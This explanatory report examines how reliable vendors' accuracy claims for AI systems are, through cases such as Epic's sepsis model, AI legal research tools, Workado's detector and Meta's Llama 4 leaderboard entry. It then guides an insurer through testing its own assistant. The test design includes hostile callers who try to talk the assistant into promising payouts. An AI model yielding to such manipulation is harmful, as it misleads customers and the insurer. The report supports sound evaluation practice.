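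### How a true figure can mislead

Even if a vendor answers all seven questions honestly, its error rate can still mislead. One common reason is that the test's mix of questions differs from what real callers ask. Suppose the assistant gets 0.5% of simple questions wrong, such as those about office hours, and 12% of questions about what a policy covers. A test with nine simple questions for every one about cover produces an error rate of 1.65%. If four in ten real callers ask about cover, the error rate across all callers will be 5.1%. Model developers have a similar choice on a larger scale, because they decide which public benchmarks to report. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 635 of them.

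A vendor can also run several tests and report only the best result. If the true error rate is 2.5%, a test of 1,000 questions has about a 13% chance of showing an error rate below 2%. If the vendor runs five such tests, each with fresh questions, the chance that at least one shows a rate below 2% is about 50%. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a team may discard a disappointing run over a fault in the setup but look less hard for faults in a good one.

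Having test questions in a model's training data can inflate its scores, and so can using the same test repeatedly during development. The vendor's engineers run the 1,000 questions, find errors, rewrite the prompt and run the same questions again. After twenty rounds, the assistant handles those questions well, but its score is no longer a good guide to how it will handle others. The insurer should ask for results on questions that nobody used during development.

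A vendor may also test with the largest available model, set to reason at length, but sell a cheaper plan that uses a smaller one. Even the same model can behave differently depending on how it is accessed, as the comparison of OpenAI's chat window with its API showed. The insurer needs results for the plan in its own contract.

Failures that the vendor never reports are the hardest to detect. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information about AI systems rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. The vendor might have tested whether the assistant promises to pay claims, disliked the result and left it out of the evidence it provides. A customer can ask for a list of every evaluation the vendor ran on the current version, even if the list leaves out the results. The vendor could still omit an evaluation, but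 it would then be making a false statement to a customer, which is riskier than staying silent.

### How much developers leave out

Even the largest companies' reports commonly omit such details. For the latest Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues had two people score every company on every indicator, and the two agreed 89% of the time before discussing their differences. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat the tests. Four companies published risk test results when they released their models.

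The fall in the index's average score is weaker evidence than it looks, because 55 of the indicators were new and only 9 carried over unchanged. The models also date from the first half of 2025. But IBM scored 95 out of 100, so a company can disclose what the index covers if it wants to. IBM probably has less to lose from disclosure, though, than a company whose methods rivals want to copy.

Reuel and colleagues gathered about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models and checked whether each included the minimum settings needed to rerun the test, such as the temperature and the limit on length. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders supplied about 17% of the basic settings and the developers supplied none. Some settings may be missing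 because the database draws on leaderboards, which can omit details that a developer reported in an appendix. A buyer who relies on the leaderboard won't see those details either.

Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Among all pairs with more than one reporter, the share that differed by that much was 7.2%, and neither figure accounts for chance variation, so it is hard to say how often a second measurement would change a buyer's decision.

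Buyers of business software tend to get the least safety information. In Staufer and colleagues' index, 66% of the safety fields were blank for products that automate office work, compared with 44% for chat products. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, even the developers of leading models rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks, which cover topics such as fairness and privacy.

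In a *safety framework*, a developer of advanced models commits to testing for particular extreme dangers and sets out what it will do if it finds them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%.

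A young industry can be expected to score low against nuclear-industry practice, and the scores apply to written commitments, which may be better or worse than what the companies do. The finding that developers hedge major decisions, such as whether to pause development, with phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" is more useful to a buyer. This wording makes it difficult for an outsider to show later that a developer broke a commitment. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that the labs define what safety means, judge whether they have met their own standards and interpret the results.

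Developers also rewrite their promises, often without drawing attention to it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) followed 710 commitments through twelve revisions of these frameworks. Where the developer published an account of its changes, that account did not identify 64% of the material ones, or 30% if a general hint counts as identification. For example, OpenAI replaced a commitment to keep enabling outside research and government access with a discretionary clause about third-party evaluation in the next version, and didn't mention this among the twelve changes it listed.

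Zhu also found that three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. The proportion drops to just under half if the 173 new commitments are included. Language models did much of the classification and no second person checked it independently, so the percentages are approximate.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to certain danger limits. Readers can easily check this finding against the documents. The index's grades are matters of judgement, and the institute exists to reduce large-scale risks. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and three companies failed. Leading labs have since agreed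 to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

These revisions show the insurer that a company can weaken a promise it is free to edit, though a weaker safety framework won't make the assistant any worse at explaining an excess. Zhu found nine cases in which a company changed a document's text but kept the same web address or version label. If the vendor's accuracy figure is on a web page, the insurer should save a dated copy and get the wording into the contract.

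### The case for taking the vendor's word

An insurer that disregarded everything a vendor says about its own product would lose a lot of good evidence. The vendor sees far more of the system than an outsider does, so it can find out why answers went wrong as well as how many did. Publication wouldn't give outsiders the same view, because companies have legitimate reasons to keep many details of safety and security confidential, as Brundage and colleagues accept. But the vendor's access helps a customer only if the vendor looks for problems and reports what it finds. In Reuel and colleagues' comparison, developers had better access than outsiders but disclosed less about their tests.

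The argument from speed is stronger. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks because AI systems change often. A vendor can rerun its 1,000 questions overnight, before customers see the new version, while an outside evaluator may not know about the change. It is hard to see who else could check routine updates. The insurer still needs a promise that the vendor will rerun the test after each update and share the result. The vendor also has to know when its supplier changes the model, but at least six of the 13 developers in Wan and colleagues' index disclosed no protocol for versions and their retirement.

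Self-attestation saves money because the vendor pays for one test and all its customers can read the result, whereas a small broker could never afford its own evaluation. That is a good reason to let the vendor run the test, but the vendor should still supply more than a number, since sending a customer the settings and the marked answers costs almost nothing once the test exists. The vendor may reasonably refuse to publish the questions, which could end up in a model's training data, but it can show them to a customer in confidence.

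Liability should make a vendor careful about what it says, because a false statement can lead to a claim for misrepresentation or breach of contract. This works best for specific statements, because a court can decide whether an assistant exceeded a 2% error rate on an agreed test but not whether it has "industry-leading accuracy". Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own safety framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. To avoid a fine, a developer could keep its commitments or write vaguer ones.

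Fear of liability can also lead vendors to withhold evidence. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies say less about risks than about capabilities partly because risk results could expose them to lawsuits. An insurer therefore gets most of the benefit of liability by putting the vendor's figure in the contract. If a vendor advertises 2% but will warrant only 5%, some of the gap is due to its lawyers' caution, but 5% is probably the safer figure for planning.

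Manufacturers have vouched for ordinary goods for decades. In the EU, the makers of most household electrical appliances sign their own declarations of conformity, and few people would want an outside laboratory to approve every model of toaster. Brundage and colleagues are more critical of companies "checking their own homework" and cite a poor record in other industries. Many of them work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have an interest in the question too. But toasters are easier to check, for reasons that don't apply to AI systems. Toasters have published standards, two of the same model behave alike and continue to do so after the sale, and an inspector can buy one in a shop and test it. The owner of a faulty one will often notice.

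Unlike a toaster, the insurer's assistant changes after the sale, and there is no agreed standard for its accuracy. A customer who is wrongly told that the policy covers a burst pipe may not discover the mistake until the kitchen has flooded. The comparison with a toaster would be fair if the assistant only gave callers the office's opening hours.

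## What outsiders found when they checked vendors' claims

Buyers can seldom compare a vendor's figure with an independent measurement of the same product. One of the longest public records of such comparisons concerns Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to a large share of American hospitals. Epic also supplies models that use those records to predict which patients are in danger.

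### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection and a leading cause of death in hospitals. In 2018 Epic released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic reported an *AUROC* of 0.76 to 0.83 from tests at three sites. The AUROC is the chance that the model scores a patient with sepsis higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

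Researchers at the University of Michigan then checked the model against their own hospital's records. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covered 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, and reported an AUROC of 0.63. With the alert set at a score of 6, the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases and still raised an alarm on 18% of all stays. Staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

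Epic disputed the study. As Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and skipped the tuning that a hospital should do first. It added that the alerts would probably have caught 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. That is a fair point, and the number comes from the study. The complaint about the threshold is weaker, because the AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, and a higher threshold would have missed even more cases.

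Most of the disagreement was about what counts as predicting sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by using signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and discarded scores from after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and meant little to hospitals or patients.

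Later studies of the same model mostly supported Michigan's findings. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled results from 11 sites and more than 920,000 patients and found an overall score of 0.65. Scores at individual sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside results ranging from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

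Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can train further on its own patients, and reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this performance, finding AUROCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92 at four health systems, across 227,091 patient encounters. Andrew Wong and Singh worked on both this study and the 2021 one, which had found that the first version performed worse than Epic reported.

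Even so, hospitals needed to know more than the confirmed figure. When Wong and colleagues set the model to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged didn't have sepsis. The score threshold needed to catch that share ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital couldn't safely copy another's setting. On Epic's advice, the researchers also excluded patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, which removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

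The definition of sepsis still makes a large difference too. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version in a Boston-area hospital group without showing clinicians the scores. They then checked the same predictions for 198,494 encounters against three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.85 under a public-health surveillance definition, 0.89 under the one researchers favour and 0.94 under the one Medicare uses to judge hospitals, and a vendor could honestly have published any of these figures.

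By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### Epic's other models

Patel and colleagues searched for every peer-reviewed outside test of Epic's models between 2018 and 2025 and found 22 studies. The table compares the pooled results with Epic's own figures and adds the newer sepsis model.

| Epic model | Epic's AUROC | Outside AUROC | Outside evidence |
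|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 studies, 542,983 patients |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 study, 63,775 patients |
| Sepsis, version 2 | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 | 4 health systems, 227,091 encounters |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 studies, 145,595 patients |
| Death within about a year | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 studies, 217,885 patients |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 studies, 93,863 patients |
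| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 3 studies, 922,754 patients |

Some of the shortfalls look smaller in light of which patients were studied. Two of the three studies of the end-of-life model covered only cancer patients, who are harder to rank because they are all seriously ill. The third study followed 215,731 people aged 65 or over and found 0.82, much closer to Epic's 0.89. For readmission, three hospitals at Duke University got between 0.72 and 0.76, in line with Epic's claim, while a study of 467 patients on intravenous antibiotics at home got 0.51. A hospital would want to know which of these groups its own patients resemble.

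The missed-appointments model performed poorly even on ordinary outpatients. Its larger outside test covered more than 92,000 of them in one health network, and the AUROC was 0.58.

### Legal research tools

Lawyers have embarrassed themselves in court by citing cases that a chatbot invented. In 2023 and 2024, the companies that dominate legal research marketed AI tools as the solution. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said its tool avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's trusted content. Both tools used retrieval, much like the insurer's assistant.

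In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested vendors' claims about AI legal research tools with just over 200 questions, registered publicly beforehand to guard against cherry-picking. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it stated something false or cited a source that didn't support it. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%. Lexis+ AI gave accurate, properly supported answers to 65%, and the Westlaw tool to 42%. The rest were incomplete, because the tool declined to answer or cited nothing.

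The first version of the study tested Ask Practical Law AI, a narrower Thomson Reuters product, instead of the Westlaw tool that competes with Lexis+ AI. According to LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024), Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers' repeated requests for access to the Westlaw tool. After critics complained about the omission, the team tested that tool too and found that it hallucinated nearly twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

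Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy. It had used hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a third settled disagreements. The company suggested the researchers had asked kinds of questions its customers rarely or never ask.

This is partly right. The published version of the study, *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), classifies 22 of its 202 questions as resting on a false premise. One asks for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight meant for someone's solar panels. Another 30 ask for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. But those 52 questions can't account for the whole gap. The Westlaw tool answered about 85 questions accurately. Even if all 85 were among the 150 more ordinary questions, its accuracy on those would be only 57%. The two sides may also have defined accuracy differently, since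 Thomson Reuters didn't say whether its graders marked down a correct answer with a missing citation.

Even at the 90% accuracy given in the reply, the tool is wrong about one time in ten, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it avoids hallucinations. Thomson Reuters did warn users on the tool's home page that it could produce inaccuracies, so a careful customer would have found a more honest statement there than in the marketing.

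LexisNexis also said that its internal research showed a lower rate, as Lerner reported for the legal news service Law360 Pulse. Its advertised claim was true in the narrowest sense, because its links did lead to real documents. When the researchers asked about notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case in which another judge wrote the opinion. LexisNexis also used the study where it helped the company. Its *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* advertised the first version's comparison with its rival's product.

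These results describe earlier versions of the products, as LLRX (2026) warns in *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?*, so it would be unfair to quote 33% against a tool on sale today. The same article notes that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' current AI product. One brief can't establish an error rate, but it does show that the problem hasn't gone away.

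Vendors run the most prominent newer tests themselves or stay out of tests run by others. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes an evaluation in which experienced attorneys reviewed CoCounsel's work on 50 complex tasks. Alexander works for Thomson Reuters, which designed the benchmark. Vaquill, a competitor, says that Westlaw declined to take part in a 2025 test by the evaluation firm Vals AI and that Lexis withdrew. If so, a law firm choosing between Westlaw and Lexis today has less outside evidence than it had in 2024.

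### Workado's AI detector

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool for judging whether a person or an AI wrote a piece of text. It advertised the tool to marketers, students and other writers from 2022 to 2024, and eventually claimed it was 98.3% accurate. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) described the basis for that figure in its complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025).

Workado had taken a free model from the internet and hadn't tested it. Two Norwegian students had made the model for their undergraduate thesis, *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models* (Sivesind and Winje, 2023). They trained it to tell research abstracts written by people from those written by ChatGPT, and reported an accuracy of 98.2% on academic text. They also posted results for other kinds of writing, where its best accuracy was 74.5% and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written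 texts.

The students reported their results openly, and Workado used only the one that suited it. Workado also told customers that the detector had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays, which the FTC says was untrue. Discovering this required no new experiment, and a customer who knew which model the product used could have looked up the results in an afternoon.

The FTC then made a smaller mistake of its own, which shows that outsiders' numbers need checking as well as vendors'. Its press release contrasted Workado's 98% with an accuracy of "just 53 percent" on general text, and its consumer-protection chief said the product did no better than a coin toss. But 53% is the share of AI-written texts that the detector caught, while accuracy also includes how well it did on human writing. The figure comparable to 98.3% is 74.5%, which is still much lower.

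Workado settled without formally acknowledging wrongdoing, according to CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors' capabilities*. The FTC made the order final in August 2025. Workado may not advertise the accuracy of its AI detectors unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time, and it had to email its customers about the settlement. It must also post a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim, according to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025).

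### Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' records and drafts clinical notes, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement ending an inquiry into these claims (*Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*). His office had concluded that the figures were "likely inaccurate", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

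The case is famous, but it is poor evidence about the product because the published accounts of the settlement give no other error rate to compare with the company's. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and said it believed its rate was accurate, Healthcare Dive reported. The company paid nothing. According to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*, the settlement instead put stricter conditions on its future marketing.

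There are still good reasons to doubt the figure. To support a rate below one in 100,000, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. The rate also depends on how "severe" is defined. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* quotes a definition of hallucination as output that is "incorrect or misleading", which covers far more than the severe errors the company counted. A hospital could reasonably have asked Pieces how many summaries it had checked, who checked them, and how many errors it classed as less than severe.

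### Llama 4 on a public leaderboard

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Meta's announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, gave a score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. The score is a chess-style rating. Meta's entry came second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

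The version Meta released differed from the one on the leaderboard. People who used the released model noticed that it lacked the leaderboard entry's chatty, emoji-filled style. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder reported in *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) that the experimental leaderboard version had consistently given longer and more heavily formatted answers. When LMArena ranked the released version, it reportedly came 32nd, according to a user's post cited in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. It finished below several models that had been available for some time.

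Meta said that it experiments with many versions and that the one it entered on LMArena was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* concedes that LMArena's rules didn't specifically forbid customised entries and that Meta had put the word "experimental" in the entry's name. LMArena changed its rules and said, in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please voters.

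In this dispute an outside organisation did the measuring, with thousands of strangers as judges, whereas in the others the vendor had measured its own product or borrowed a figure that suited it. Nobody has suggested that the organisation got the score wrong, but the score was for a model that customers couldn't download. A buyer who checked only whether the test was independent would have missed this.

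### Developers' benchmark scores

In principle, anyone with access to a model can rerun the public benchmarks that its developer reports. The evaluation cards that Reuel and colleagues designed show buyers which scores only the developer has reported. If someone else has also reported a score, it may differ from the developer's just because they ran the test differently.

*The novelty exposed* (2026) reviews 40 technical reports on models that anyone can download. Eight included an evaluation by a third party. In 22, the developers had copied some or all of their competitors' scores from other reports, and they had rerun the competing models under one set-up in only 8. A chart in which a new model narrowly beats three others may therefore combine results from four different test procedures. Developers sometimes have to copy scores because they can't run another company's model, but they should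 mark the copied scores in the report.

Scores reported under the same benchmark name may come from different tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that different releases of Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, aren't directly comparable. Developers also differ in which benchmarks they report. Two of the Indian models had no published score on GPQA Diamond, a widely used set of hard science questions. Their developers may never have run it, or may have disliked the result, and there isn't enough public information to tell which.

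*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examines this problem in cybersecurity. The researchers compared each benchmark's documentation with its published code and sometimes found the two incomplete or inconsistent. They then scored ten models using both the original procedures and standardised ones. They describe their own settings as a choice, not necessarily the correct reading of the benchmark. Two honest testers can therefore get different scores from the same model and questions without either making a mistake.

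Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, runs many of the same benchmarks as developers with its own software. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) compares 824 of the company's scores on 13 benchmarks with the developers' scores for the same models, to decide how much weight each result deserves in a ranking. The paper warns that the two scores in a pair may come from different settings, so a gap of two or three points is weak evidence that anyone exaggerated. A deployer has more reason to worry if an outsider used the settings in the deployer's contract and still got a much lower score.

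### How often vendors' figures fail

The Workado, Pieces and Llama 4 cases are well known because something appeared to be wrong, so they can't show how often vendors' claims are wrong. Regulators don't announce that a company's advertising was accurate, and a hospital that confirms its vendor's figure has little reason to write a paper about it.

The review by Patel and colleagues is less selective, because they searched for all published tests of Epic's models, whatever the outcome. Counting both versions of the sepsis model, the outside results supported Epic's figure for three of the seven models in the table, were slightly below it for one and were well below it for three. The review covers only one company, whose models produce risk scores rather than conversation. Patel and colleagues also suspect a bias in the other direction, though nobody knows which bias is larger. Studies with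 poor results may be less likely to be published, which would make the outside figures too favorable.

Outsiders can also test only the products they can get access to. The Michigan researchers worked at a hospital that used Epic's model and held the patients' records. The students' detector was free to download. The Stanford-led team couldn't test Westlaw's main tool until after the team had released its first results. Vendors that refuse access altogether seldom appear in studies like these, and their figures may be better or worse than those of the vendors that do.

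### Why the figures differed

The cases are more useful for showing what goes wrong. Most of the gaps had more than one cause.

| Cause | Examples | Would a more candid vendor cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Different population or questions | Epic's end-of-life model, Westlaw's tool, Workado | Partly. The vendor can describe its test, but often can't predict the result elsewhere |
| Different definition of error | Sepsis, legal hallucinations | Mostly, if the vendor states its definition and the buyer decides whether it is the right one |
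| Different version | Llama 4 | Yes |
| Selective reporting | Workado | Yes |
| Falsehood | Workado's account of its training data, according to the FTC | Yes |

Pieces is missing from the table because, without a second figure, nobody can say what the gap was, let alone what caused it.

Vendors' claims were outright false less often than the headlines suggest. Epic's sepsis figure was correct by Epic's definition, LexisNexis's links led to real documents, and LMArena had measured Meta's score. One more sentence in each announcement would have given customers most of the information they needed. Meta, for example, could have written that the version on the leaderboard wasn't the one available for download.

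It is harder for customers to let a vendor, even a candid one, define what counts as an error. Dutta and colleagues showed that three respectable definitions of sepsis give three different scores, and a hospital that Medicare will judge has a reason to prefer one of those definitions. The insurer faces a similar choice. If the assistant correctly says that a policy covers burst pipes but leaves out the £500 excess, the vendor may mark the answer right while the claims department marks it wrong. The insurer should decide how to mark such cases before it sees any results.

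Differences between populations limit what a vendor can tell its customers more than anything else does. Workado could have corrected its claim, since the results for ordinary text were already public. Epic couldn't have told each hospital in advance that the right threshold was 14 or 37, because that depended on the hospital's patients and how quickly its laboratory ran blood counts. Patel and colleagues therefore advise hospitals to at least run such a model silently on their own patients before anyone acts on its scores. The insurer's vendor is in the same position as Epic. It can disclose that it changed the model in September and counted transfers to a human as correct answers, but it has never seen the insurer's forty policy booklets or heard from its Polish-speaking customers.

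## Designing and running a test of a system's behaviour

The insurer has the forty policy booklets and the Polish-speaking customers, so it can run the test that its vendor couldn't. Government guidance on how to do this is recent and partly still in draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) sets out draft practices for technical staff, including those at deployers. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026) gives a four-stage method for building a test around an organisation's own objectives. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) goes through the steps in order. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the EU, and it covers automatically graded tests of models with existing questions. A deployer that writes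 its own questions about a finished product therefore has to adapt it.

### Start from the claim

An organisation that wants evidence usually looks first at the data it already has. Suppose the insurer tried the assistant in 10,000 conversations last spring and received 12 complaints. The complaint rate of 0.12% is low, but it leaves out customers who haven't yet discovered that an answer was wrong.

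Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, describe the same mistake with self-driving cars. California made companies report how often their test cars' automation disengaged. Ranking the companies by these figures would be misleading because each chose its own roads and vehicles. The state also says it didn't intend the reports for comparing companies. Lin and colleagues propose an *evaluation contract*, a written specification of what has to be true for the data to support the claim. The evaluator starts with the claim or decision, then works out what evidence it needs. They designed the contract for comparing systems already in use and haven't tested it in practice, but it also suits a single claim about a new product.

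The insurer first writes down its decision to let the assistant answer customers without human review if fewer than 2% of the assistant's answers misstate a policy. Then it fills in the terms of the contract.

| Term | Question | The insurer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What does the claim say the system can do? | Answer customers' questions without misstating their policies |
| Exposure | Errors out of how many of what? | Out of all answers given, leaving out transfers to a human |
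| Domain | For which users and conditions? | Home and motor customers, in every language offered, with the current forty booklets |
| Capture | Who records and classifies the results? | The test software logs every answer, and claims handlers set the marking rules |
| Governance | Who controls the data and the verdict? | The claims department, because the project team wants to launch |

The complaints data fail on capability and capture. They count unhappy customers, and only the ones who noticed something wrong and wrote in.

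### Decide what counts as an error

The insurer counts an answer as wrong if it would leave the customer mistaken about what the policy covers, costs or requires. Leaving out the £500 excess is therefore an error, but giving the wrong office hours is not, because the claim being tested is about policies. The insurer records those other mistakes separately. It also grades each error by severity. It counts transfers to a human as neither right nor wrong, whereas the vendor scored 300 of them as correct.

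Two people applying this rule may still disagree. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) tested rules for judging AI answers about the news by having two experts mark the same answers independently. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and required at least 0.67. Their experts reached 0.83 on what type of source an answer cited and 0.72 on whether the answer was neutral. When experts kept disagreeing about a rule, the researchers usually took this to mean the rule was unclear and rewrote it.

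Most of these researchers work for Forum AI, which builds such tests, but any deployer can run the same check cheaply. The insurer picks 100 answers, making sure a good number are wrong, and asks two claims handlers to mark them separately. A random 100 might contain only two errors, too few to show whether the handlers agree on what counts as an error.

### Draw the cases from real traffic

The insurer randomly samples 400 questions from calls, emails and chats. The sample covers a full year because some problems, such as burst pipes, are seasonal. The insurer removes personal details but keeps the spelling mistakes and half-finished sentences. Goldfarb and colleagues warn that a test made only of polished expert questions will miss important failures. Last year's customers were dealing with people and may ask a machine different things, so the sample only approximates the questions the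 assistant will receive.

About 40 of the 400 questions will be in Polish. If the assistant gets 4 of those wrong, the true error rate for Polish speakers could plausibly be from 4% to 23%. The insurer therefore draws extra Polish questions, reports their results separately, and weights them at their real share of one-tenth when it calculates the overall error rate.

Rare and hostile cases also need their own samples. Claims handlers write 100 questions about unusual situations, such as a policyholder's death or two overlapping policies, and another 100 in which a caller tries to talk the assistant into something it shouldn't do, perhaps by claiming that a manager has already agreed to pay. If hostile callers make up 1% of real traffic, adding those 100 cases to the main 400 would make them a fifth of the test, and the overall error rate would no longer reflect how the assistant handles ordinary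 customers.

### Fix the system and write down the analysis

The insurer tests the assistant its customers will use, through the same chat window and with the same forty booklets in the folder. It records the model's exact name, the versions of the system prompt and the booklets, the settings, the tools and the date. It also asks the vendor to change nothing until the test is over. The International Network warns that different hosting companies may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, so the insurer records the host's name too.

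In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against lowering the temperature to make answers steadier unless the system will run at that lower temperature, because the change can shift the average score as well as reduce the noise. Answers can still vary at a temperature of zero, for example because of how the host groups requests.

The insurer keeps all 400 questions for the final score and uses a separate set for any adjustments, such as changing how it divides the booklets into searchable passages. The network suggests looking at two to five questions by hand, tuning on most of the rest, and keeping 20–30% unseen for the final score. These shares are rules of thumb for evaluators who do a lot of tuning, and the insurer does little.

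Before it runs the final test, the insurer writes down how it will analyse the results. Researchers call this *preregistration*, and the Stanford-led team did it before testing the legal research tools. The network's version includes drafting the report before anyone connects the model, which quickly reveals numbers that nobody had planned to collect. The insurer's plan says:

- that the claim fails if the whole 95% confidence interval is above 2%, and passes if the whole interval is below it;
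- what happens if the interval includes 2%;
- which answers the insurer will exclude, such as those lost to a network fault;
- which groups of customers it will report separately.

The plan should also include a *power analysis* to check whether 400 questions are enough. With perfect marking, the claim would fail if the assistant made 14 or more errors and pass if it made 2 or fewer. If the true error rate were 4%, the claim would fail nearly three-quarters of the time, and at 3%, about a third of the time. At 1%, which easily meets the claim, the claim would pass only about a quarter of the time. A test of 400 questions is therefore reasonable for finding out whether the vendor's figure is badly wrong, but the result will often be inconclusive.

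### Run the test

The insurer starts with a pilot of 20 spare questions and reads every answer. Pilots tend to reveal mundane faults, such as a folder that failed to load or a log that cuts off long replies. The insurer then runs all 400 questions and keeps complete records, including each question, the passages the assistant retrieved, the answer and the mark.

An *automated grader*, which is another language model, marks the answers. It receives each question, the right pages of the booklet, the assistant's answer and the claims handlers' rules. It flags 18 answers as wrong.

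### What 18 errors in 400 answers means

The rate of 4.5% (18 out of 400) describes only the 400 test questions, but the insurer wants to know the rate for all the questions its customers will ask. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* calls accuracy on the test questions "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on the wider set "generalized accuracy", and notes that evaluators often report one number without saying which they mean. Evaluators need to account for chance in the selection of questions only when they estimate generalized accuracy.

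The Wilson interval does this for a simple proportion. With *p* for the observed rate, *n* for the number of answers and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 18 in 400, the interval runs from about 2.9% to 7.0%.

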